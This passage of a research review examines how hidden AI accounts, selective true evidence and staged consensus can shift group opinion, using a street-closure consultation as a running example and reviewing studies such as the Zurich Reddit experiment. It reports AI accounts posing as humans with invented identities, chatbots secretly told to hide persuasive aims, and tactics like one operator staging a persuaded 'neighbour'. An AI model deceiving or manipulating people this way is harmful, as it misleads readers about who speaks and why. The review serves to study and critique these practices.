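and solving for x gives 81% of the starting average plus 19% of the accounts' position. The residents settle at about 59 instead of 100. They cover nearly all of that distance within seven rounds, so months of further posting would gain the operator very little.

The same formulas show how much depends on the accounts' share of what residents read:

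| Accounts' share of residents' attention | Share of the gap closed after seven rounds, if residents have no attachment to their first view | Share of the gap closed in the end, if they keep 30% weight on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (one account beside sixty residents) | 11% | 4% |
| 10% | 52% | 19% |
| 40% (forty accounts beside sixty residents) | 97% | 48% |

In these models, forty accounts shift a group's opinion more than one does only because they take up more attention. A single account that a platform showed to everybody could shift it as much. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, separated the number of accounts from how often their posts were seen, using a simulated social network whose members were language models. Either one or four hostile accounts pushed a position, but every member always saw one hostile post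 per round. Four accounts did not reliably shift opinion more than one. People may respond differently, since Song and colleagues found that the same arguments persuaded people more when three AI agents took turns presenting them.

Studies of real people give the averaging models modest support. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 341 people rated political statements, saw other participants' ratings and could revise their own. People whose rating was further from the others' average tended to move further towards it, but the correlation was only about 0.32. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK gave their stance on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. They often kept exactly the same stance, and those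 who changed it tended to move further than language models predicted. The small, regular steps in averaging models may describe how a whole group's opinion drifts, but they poorly describe how one person changes their mind.

### A fixed source that is right

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) used DeGroot's model to study when a group that averages in this way will arrive at the truth. They assumed that each person starts with the true answer plus an independent error. They proved that a large society's opinions converge on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as the society grows. A member's influence is the weight of their starting opinion in the final consensus, and it is greatest for people whom other influential people trust.

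A small group can keep errors from averaging out across a society, even if nobody listens to it very closely. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone pays it at least some minimum of attention, directly or through others. If such a group stays small while the society grows, its errors never average out. Forty accounts that every resident reads, and that no resident influences, are an extreme case. In DeGroot's model they fully determine the final opinion, however many residents take part. The model also assumes correlation neglect, meaning that people don't correct for hearing the same information repeatedly.

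But a group that fails Golub and Jackson's condition can still reach the right answer. Suppose sixty residents estimate the daily traffic at the junction, and each is typically off by 1,000 cars. Their average will typically be off by about 130 if their errors are independent, and by about 460 if the errors correlate at 0.2. In DeGroot's model, AI accounts that keep repeating the council's correct count of 4,000 would bring everybody to exactly 4,000, which is more accurate than either average. If the accounts' figure were off by 1,000, everybody would end up with that same error.

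A fixed source helps when it is more accurate than the residents' average would have been, which is easier when the residents share a mistake. If all sixty overestimate the traffic because they only notice the junction at rush hour, talking to each other will never correct the error, but an accurate outsider can. However, the group loses the ability to reach the truth without relying on one source to be right, and residents can't know this if the accounts look like forty neighbours.

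The example works because traffic has a correct figure. There is no such figure for checking the accounts' position on the closure, even if every sentence they post is true. When the residents' average rises from 50 to 59, they may have learned facts that gave them good reasons to support the closure, or they may have drifted towards what seemed to be the local view. The averaging models can't be used to tell which happened, because they include opinions and weights but no reasons.

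### Choosing among true findings

In other models, which do include evidence, someone can mislead a group by choosing which true findings it sees. Suppose that twenty sound studies have examined whether street closures hurt local shops. Twelve favour the conclusion that they do (A) and eight favour the conclusion that they don't (B), since sound studies can disagree by chance. If each study shifts the odds towards its conclusion by a factor of 1.5, the eight for B cancel eight of those for A, leaving four. Someone who starts at even odds and reads all twenty should therefore end at 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1 for A, a probability of 84%.

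The street's operator wants the closure and posts only the eight studies that favour B. Readers who treat these as all the evidence arrive at odds of 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, which makes them 96% confident in B. The complete evidence favours A, and less strongly than that. An operator on the other side would post only the other twelve studies and leave readers 99% confident in A. They would be right to favour A, but far too certain of it.

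In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled this strategy on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In their model, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works, say, 55% of the time. The scientists don't know whether the new treatment is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who believe it is better try it on some patients and share the results with their colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule.

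The simulated policy makers run no trials. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and learn from the scientists they follow and from a propagandist, who passes on all the results in which the new treatment happened to do badly and no others. In many of the simulations, the scientists became nearly certain that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse, even though nobody had invented or altered a result.

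Small trials produce plenty of misleading results for the propagandist to share. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a trial with ten patients has a 26% chance of fewer than five successes, which would favour the old treatment. The chance of fewer than fifty successes in a trial with 100 patients is about 13%, and the chance of fewer than 500 in a trial with 1,000 is below 0.1%. The policy makers were therefore harder to mislead when trials were large or the new treatment was much better. They were also harder to mislead when they followed more scientists. Adding scientists to the field often did not help if each policy maker still followed the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from.

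Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's belief in the better treatment changes in each round according to

new belief = old belief × Y_S × Y_P

where Y_S is the scientists' effect and is greater than 1, and Y_P is the propagandist's effect and is less than 1. If their product is below 1, a long scientific debate makes policy makers' beliefs worse, because it gives the propagandist more time. The outcome also depends partly on repetition, since a policy maker could receive the same result from a scientist and from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this, the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead.

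A propagandist with a research budget can do something similar without waiting for other people's results. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist's best plan is to run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the failures. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, this produces about 450 genuine trials in which it failed.

Selective reporting can distort beliefs even when nobody intends it to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still approached the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results chosen at random, and never faster. An AI account that always posted one study for the closure and one against would create the same problem, whether or not it was labeled as AI.

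Selective evidence can also mislead AI readers. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), most models accepted rumours after reading true posts that other AI agents had selected and arranged.

### What concealment adds to selection

The policy makers in the tobacco model weigh each result correctly but never ask why they are seeing it. Readers who know that an advocate chose the evidence can ask, and the answer can change their conclusion completely. In the example about shops, where each study points to the truth 60% of the time, the same eight studies justify very different beliefs:

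| What the reader believes about the eight studies | Justified confidence in B |
|---|---|
| Eight neighbours each came across one study by chance | 96% |
| An advocate looked for eight favourable studies among twenty | 63% |
| An advocate looked for eight favourable studies among fifty | 50% |
| An advocate posted every favourable study out of twenty | 16% |

An advocate who looks for eight studies favouring B among twenty will find them 98% of the time if B is true and 58% of the time if B is false, so finding them is only weak evidence for B. Among fifty studies, the advocate will almost always find eight either way, so the posts are almost no evidence. If readers know that the advocate posted every favourable study out of twenty, they can infer that the other twelve favoured A and reach the same 84% probability for A as someone who has read all twenty.

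Hiding the operator therefore does more harm here than it did in most of the experiments on repeated sources. Forty invented neighbours lead readers to believe they are in the situation described in the first row, when they are actually in one of the others. An AI label alone wouldn't correct this, because readers still wouldn't know that one interested party chose the studies. The problem would be the same if a human campaigner had chosen them, though an AI makes it easier to search a large literature for convenient results.

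People can learn more from selected evidence than from random evidence if they know how it was selected. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows this for some patterns of error, including the bell curve. Suppose a resident measures the noise outside ten times and posts only the loudest reading. If the errors follow a bell curve, that reading will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, but it will vary less than a randomly chosen reading would. Readers who know how the resident chose it can subtract the 1.5 standard deviations and get a better estimate than a random reading would give. Without that knowledge, they will think the street is louder than it is.

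All this assumes that readers make the correction, but in experiments people correct too little. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender saw clues about a hidden number and could show some of them to a receiver, up to one in some versions of the game and up to three in others. Senders could not invent clues. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for guessing correctly. Some senders had only as many clues as they could show, while others had ten or fifty. Receivers knew how many clues the sender had.

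Most senders showed the most favourable clues they had, although a minority did not when the hidden number was low. Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more clues to choose from, but they still guessed too high, so knowing about the selection only partly protected them. Residents reading about the street would usually be at a greater disadvantage, because they don't know how many studies exist.

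People also tend to overlook what a sender leaves out. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, some senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more sceptical. Similarly, residents who read about the fall in collisions may not wonder why nobody has mentioned the buses, even if they know that a campaign wrote the comment.

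The tobacco campaign suggests that showing readers who is behind a message isn't always enough to protect them. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, whose name showed who was behind it, sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to the industry. Weatherall and colleagues still think the wider strategy was probably an important reason why regulation and public attitudes took so long to change, though they accept that their model can't prove this. Some of the most effective propagandists were also prestigious scientists, which made it hard for policy makers to know whom to ignore.

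### Falling silent

An operator can also change what a group appears to think without changing anyone's mind. According to the spiral of silence theory, which the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s, people who believe they are in the minority tend to keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the minority look smaller, which discourages others who agree with them from speaking up.

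Suppose the residents discuss the closure in an online group where people post every week. Thirty support it and thirty oppose it. Ten of the opponents always post, ten post only if at least 28% of the previous week's posts were on their side, and ten only if at least 45% were. The supporters have the same thresholds. With no AI accounts, each side writes half the posts and everybody keeps posting.

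When forty accounts join in support, the opponents' share falls to 30 posts out of 100. The ten most cautious opponents stop posting, which reduces the share to 20 out of 90, or 22%. The next ten then stop, leaving 10 posts out of 80. The group now looks seven to one in favour, although the residents are still evenly split and nobody has posted anything false.

If the platform then deletes the forty accounts, the ten remaining opponents write a quarter of the posts. The next ten need a share of 28% before they will post, so they stay silent and the discussion still looks three to one in favour. If the thresholds were 25% and 40%, all of them would return. A single hidden account would have had no effect, because it would have reduced the opponents' share only from 50% to 49%. The damage in this example comes from the number of accounts and the belief that they are neighbours. Opponents who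 could see that one operator ran all forty might have ignored them and kept posting.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process in networks where people see only the opinions of those they are connected to. In a highly polarised network, bots making up only 2–4% of participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position in the network and how densely connected it was. If the two sides are evenly matched, though, each should win about half the time without bots, so the bots' effect may be smaller than the two-in-three figure suggests.

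Network structure also affected who fell silent in simulations by Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021). *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* divided a network into communities and varied the links between them. With more links between communities, one side was more likely to fall silent everywhere, while many small communities gave a minority more places to keep speaking. For the street, this suggests that opponents who also talk in a parents' group or a shop may be harder to silence than those who meet only on one page.

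In a simulation, Keijzer and Mäs's *The strength of weak bots* found that bots with little direct influence on people could spread their message further than more influential ones, which the averaging models would not predict. People whom a bot moved only slightly stayed close enough to their friends' views to keep influencing them. A persistent account may therefore do better by nudging a few residents than by arguing with everyone.

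These findings are about simulated people. Ross and colleagues based their agents' behaviour on evidence about individuals, but the 2–4% figure comes from the simulation, not a real network. The tobacco model has the same limitation, although it draws on a historical case. Such models can show that an effect is possible and what it depends on, but their percentages are not forecasts.

Using language models as the simulated people doesn't remove the problem. Proma and colleagues gave twelve models the personal details of real participants and put them through the same experiment. Eleven followed the opinions around them more closely than the people had. Pohl and colleagues found that models could not reproduce people's initial views from a description of their background and personality, and changed opinions too often even when given the real starting views. A simulated town of such agents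 would probably exaggerate how easily forty accounts could sway a real town.

### AI agents in human groups

Experiments with mixed groups of people and AI agents avoid some of these problems. In Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, groups of 24 played a naming game for 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed everyone the same abstract shape, a tangram, to describe in one sentence. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the meanings were. People earned more for higher scores, so their only aim was to match their partner's description.

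Chen and colleagues varied the number of AI agents and measured the average similarity of the descriptions in the last round, where 1 would mean that all had the same meaning:

| AI agents | People | Final similarity | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8% |
| 8 (33%) | 16 | 0.53 | −23% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −15% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | +4% |

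With three agents, the group agreed more, mostly on words that people favored, such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve, people and agents favored different words, and agreement fell. With eighteen, agreement recovered, but the group settled on words that the agents favored, such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". People in that group were also less satisfied with the description it had settled on.

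The agents in this game had no agenda and adapted to their partners, but they resembled the fixed accounts in DeGroot's model in some ways. They all ran on the same language model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed their wording less than people did. When the researchers told eight agents to keep their own wording more firmly, agreement fell by a further 10%, but the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. Stubborn voices eventually draw everyone closer together in the averaging models, but over these 40 rounds they mainly kept the group divided.

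The rise, fall and recovery may not be a general pattern. Each condition had only enough people for one group, so chance events in that group, such as several people hitting on "rabbit" early, could have affected the result. Chen and colleagues report very small p-values, but members of a group influence each other, so they don't provide 24 independent results. The result also depended on the model, not just on AI making up a third of the group. When the eight agents ran on a smaller and less consistent model, final similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53.

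The experiment also can't show what concealment does, because everyone knew that any partner might be an AI and nobody learned which ones were or how many. Afterwards, people reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been human and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, if they thought the partner was an AI. Among the six people in the group with eighteen agents, this reluctance was absent or even reversed.

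Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's identity suppresses a tendency that protects people from its influence. This is plausible, but participants guessed a partner's identity and rated its description while looking at the same sentence, so some may have decided the partner was an AI because they disliked what it had written. A clearer test would give some groups accurate labels and others none.

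A naming game also differs from an argument about a street because players have a reason to match their partners and lose nothing of value by calling a shape a triangle instead of a rabbit. An opponent of the closure who gives in may lose a parking space, and has evidence and experience to weigh against what others say. In Friedkin–Johnsen terms, residents are probably much more attached to their starting positions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI accounts would change residents' views on the closure, but better evidence that they could change the words used to discuss it. If forty accurate comments all call the plan a "school street", residents may start to call it that too and pay more attention to children's safety than to deliveries, even if no one has argued that children matter more.

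## How far accurate AI messages persuade, and whether concealment adds to it

People are more reluctant to give up an opinion than to call a shape a triangle in a naming game, where they lose nothing by doing so. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested whether undisclosed AI accounts could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users.

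### The Zurich experiment

Members of the forum post a view they hold and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the post, and the post's author awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months and received 137 deltas.

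The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how the accounts worked. The researchers screened out posts that required knowledge of events since 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three AIs. The generic AI received only the post. The personalised AI also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's posting history. The third AI was trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote sixteen replies, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

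No member of the forum had agreed to take part, though the AI's instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The researchers read every comment before it was posted to check that it was harmless, but let through many false claims about who was writing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that wrote "as a Black man".

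The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The researchers said in their defence that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The university formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish.

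Their draft claims success rates three to six times as high as the human rate. Its figures match that claim, but they exclude 583 of the 1,061 posts the AI commented on, because those posts were later deleted. If posters who awarded a delta were less likely to delete their posts, this exclusion makes the AI look more persuasive than it was. The lower half of the table assumes the worst case, in which no AI comment on a deleted post earned a delta and deletions affected all three approaches equally.

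| | Personalised AI | Generic AI | AI trained on winning comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that earned a delta, in the draft | 18.0% | 16.8% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| Multiple of the human rate | 6.7 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Share in the worst case | 8.1% | 7.6% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Multiple of the human rate | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1 |

The worst case may be too harsh, because it's unclear from the draft whether the human rate includes deleted posts, and adding them could lower that rate too. But the draft also compares the best of sixteen AI replies with every direct reply a human posted, however hasty. Its ranking of the AI against individual users partly addresses this objection. The personalised AI did better than 99% of regular commenters and 98% of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI very probably persuaded people more often than the typical commenter did, but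 by a factor of anywhere from less than two to more than six.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about accurate AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. In 42.9% of them the AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and in 64.7% it appealed to first-hand experience. An AI has neither, so these comments were not accurate. The experiment also didn't test a labelled AI, or one that could not invent a life story. It therefore can't show how far the deltas were due to good arguments, false biographies or the belief that a person was speaking. It does show that concealment can last, since according to the draft no member ever suggested that an AI had written the comments.

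### The same words under different labels

To isolate the effect of concealment, researchers have to show people the same message and vary only what people are told about its author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, did this with messages that were close to accurate. GPT-4o wrote arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. Each of 1,601 Americans then read one message. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

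Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. People who thought they were reading a human expert moved 1 point further than people who saw the AI label, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points.

If labeling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive, hiding the AI can't add much to its effect. It is better to compare the AI label with the human label than with no label, because an invented name also presents the message as written by a person. Without a label, only 39% of readers assumed a human author, and 31% guessed that it was an AI. In the comparison with the human label, concealment could still add as much as 2.9 points within the margin of error, almost a third of the average effect. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label more persuasive than a plain one.

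Conversations with a chatbot gave a similar result. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to an "expert" made no detectable difference. Some people in the expert group suspected an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

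In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a similar design. Their chatbot argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a journalist or a student. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the gap.

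Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the concealment group because they doubted that their partner was human. This removed nearly a third of the group, leaving about 180. If the doubters had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the group's average drop to about 9 points, not far from the AI group's 7. The retained group is the right one for measuring the effect of successful concealment, but people who were easier to fool may also have been easier to persuade.

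Two other findings are consistent with this. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of AI in health communication, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less effective, though less so when the arguments were strong. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert. A label may matter more when the topic is personal, but there are too few studies to be sure.

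Some of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier work, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people can rate a message poorly and still be moved by it, so Gallegos and colleagues measured support for each policy before and after the message.

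*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera was there. A complaint about lost sleep is likewise evidence only if somebody lost sleep. Concealment should therefore add most to the persuasiveness of personal reports, which an AI cannot make accurately.

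The studies of labelled text tested one message or one chatbot at a time, so they don't show what happens when forty comments come from one operator. Even if each comment would be just as persuasive with a label, hiding the operator still makes readers think they have heard from forty people.

One operator can also stage a change of mind. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an AI agent encourage 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For some of them, a second agent joined as a fellow sceptic and was persuaded in the third of five exchanges. People's attitudes changed more when the second agent was persuaded, and a second agent that stayed unconvinced reduced the change. On the street page, an operator could have one account ask how deliveries would work and then reply to the operator's other account, "That answers the question about deliveries." Both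 comments could be accurate, but readers would think one neighbour had satisfied another.

### Persuasion by the number of facts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison between AI and skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated a policy, discussed it by text and rated it again, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI shifted ratings by about 14 points out of 100, elite debaters by 8, professional canvassers by 7 and ordinary people by 5. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them.

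In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour, so the influence isn't limited to survey answers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it used about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. People rated this slower AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one, yet it persuaded them 4 points less.

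Replying quickly gives little advantage on a consultation page, where residents read comments hours or days later. But an operator can spread 37 claims over 40 short comments, which residents are more likely to read than a single long comment.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes two earlier studies, in *Science* and *Nature*, in which chatbots also persuaded people mainly by overwhelming them with information, some of it fabricated, rather than by tailoring their arguments.

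AI can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Some models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, the corrected messages still moved people by nearly 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the *Nature* study, says that chatbots were more persuasive when they gave specific evidence or examples.

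The more claims an operator makes, the harder it is to get them all right. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 12 claims in a short conversation are true is 54%. For 37 claims, it is 15%. An operator who wants to stay accurate therefore has to check more claims or make fewer. Readers seldom notice false claims, so the operator has little reason to do either.

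Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' from 7 to nearly zero. This fading would matter little for the street if the consultation closed within a few weeks.

### Hiding the aim instead of the speaker

People can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing what it has been told to argue. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the effect of disclosing each. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and all of them knew that it came from a campaign promoting the policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it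 would argue and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

At least 98% of each group recognised that their partner was an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the AI label. This means the experiment can't show what happens when a hidden AI is revealed, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say it doesn't settle whether labels help on social media feeds. It does show that learning the aim can halve the same chatbot's effect. But people saw the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, so any one of them could have caused most of the drop. The order to conceal may have annoyed people more than the attempt to persuade them.

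Other warnings have had mixed results. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that short warnings reduced persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 people. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that when people discussed a personal dispute with a flattering chatbot, a warning changed what they thought of it but not how much it influenced them.

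Hiding an aim can also force an AI to say very little. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

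The secret arguments moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. On a more sensitive three-question measure, the effect was small but detectable. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, even though people could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

The two groups read different amounts of argument, so this result doesn't show that an argument loses its force when its aim is hidden. The secret version mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When it came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more of these exchanges were no more persuaded, so brief asides may simply not persuade much. The asides also had a drawback, since users of the secret version found it slightly more biased and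 were less willing to keep using it.

In another test, closer to an online discussion, Velez and colleagues asked people to talk to the chatbot about social media and secretly told some versions to present social media favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the eight weeks of asides and 0.36 for the open conversation. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but a hidden aim had more effect when people were already discussing the subject.

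People who open the street consultation have already chosen the subject, so the AI doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise it. They can see whether each comment is for or against the closure, but not that one operator instructed an AI to write forty comments on the same side. An AI label wouldn't tell them this, but a notice such as "A campaign for the closure instructed an AI to write this" would. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that such a notice might reduce the comments' influence, though their participants knew about the campaign from the start and became more resistant only when they also saw the instructions.

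### When true information does harm

Changing someone's mind with true information may not seem like a harm. A resident who opposed the closure because of collisions has a good reason to change their mind after learning that collisions fell in the next town. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces. Much human campaigning is selective or misleading, so an accurate AI might be an improvement.

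Concealment can even bring people closer to the truth. If Ballot and colleagues are right, people lost more confidence in a conspiracy theory because they thought a human was speaking. They may still have had reason to resent the deception. Disclosure, by contrast, can weaken a correction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), warning people about a model's political bias before it tried to correct their misconceptions made the model less persuasive.

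The case for harm starts with the operator choosing which way the messages push. In Velez and colleagues' study, one open conversation moved supporters of basic income away from it and opponents towards it. That could be reasonable, because each group was hearing the other side's case. On the street page, however, all forty comments push in one direction, and the operator has chosen which facts to include, even if all of them are true.

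A useful test is whether readers would keep their new opinion if they learned who had written the comments and why. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned the aim beforehand shifted their opinions about half as much as usual. People who distrust a messenger may reject good evidence along with bad, so the difference doesn't measure manipulation. But an operator who hides the aim prevents readers from deciding for themselves how much to distrust the messenger.

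Whether it is sensible to be persuaded by a larger number of claims depends on why they persuade, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular reader. In either case, a resident who changes their mind after reading 37 true claims may be responding sensibly. But people might also treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Then 37 true but trivial points about pavement widths and parking spaces could persuade residents more than they should, even if every comment carried an AI label.

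## How accurate AI contributions can improve a discussion

The street operator's best defence is that the forty comments may leave residents better informed. Several experiments that put AI systems into human discussions support this. In some, people ended up with fewer false beliefs, and in others they raised more arguments or were more likely to get a reply.

### Correcting false beliefs

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and gave a reason. One false statement was that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of cars on US roads. Participants then saw three other responses and could change their rating. The control group saw only responses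 from other participants, while a bot wrote one of the three shown to the treatment group.

The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true and instructed it to write as "an informed citizen". The bot predicted which news outlets and style of argument would appeal to the participant, looked up relevant articles and wrote a response of up to four sentences in the first person. The researchers had warned everyone that a bot might be present, but did not label its responses.

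Over three rounds, people who saw the bot moved an average of 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only other participants. The difference is about half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a few sentences. The paper's main table of these results swaps the two groups' labels, but its text and supplementary tables have them the right way round.

The bot helped because it had information that the other participants lacked, but a person could have supplied the same information. Nobody in the control group had the answers, so the experiment can't show that a bot corrects people better than a well-prepared person would.

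The bot always gave the right verdict, but at least three of the eight sample messages in the paper contain poor reasons. One cites vaccinations and the end of the public health emergency to rebut the claim that US population trends never recovered from COVID, but neither is evidence about population growth. Another message responding to that claim rebuts a different claim, about how many states had grown. A third lists Hawaii among the West Coast states. Part of the gain may therefore have come from people accepting a correct verdict for bad reasons, and a bot whose every sentence was true might have done better or worse.

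After each statement, participants saw six responses and chose three respondents to follow in the next round. About 70% of those who could follow the bot did so at least once. Proma and colleagues report that people in the bot's group also followed better-informed humans. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. If this finding is right, one accurate participant can improve a discussion even after it leaves, because people have learned whom to listen to.

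The researchers' method of calculating these averages exaggerates the difference. They left out the most accurate response that each participant followed. For someone who followed the bot and two people, this removed the bot, but for someone who followed three people, it removed the best and left the worse two. If everyone chose people at random, and those people's errors were spread evenly from 0 to 4, two people would have an average error of 2.0, but the worse two of three would average 2.6. Since roughly half of the treatment group followed the bot in a typical round, this alone could produce a gap of about 0.3 without anyone choosing more wisely. The reported gap is 0.46, so some of it may be real.

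In a simpler and more reliable comparison, people followed the bot in each round about as often as people in the control group followed the most accurate human they could see. This suggests that people recognise accuracy fairly well whoever supplies it, which supports the argument that a true statement helps regardless of its author.

### Raising missing arguments

A discussion can also go wrong because nobody mentions an important consideration. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi tested a bot designed to prevent this. They ran one experiment in July 2024 with 1,786 people in the UK and another in December with 2,611. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI.

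The researchers first asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society for arguments on both sides, and wrote a short explanation of each. After two, five and eight minutes of discussion, a language model compared what had been said with this list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered". People were therefore mostly responsible for making the arguments sound and the list balanced.

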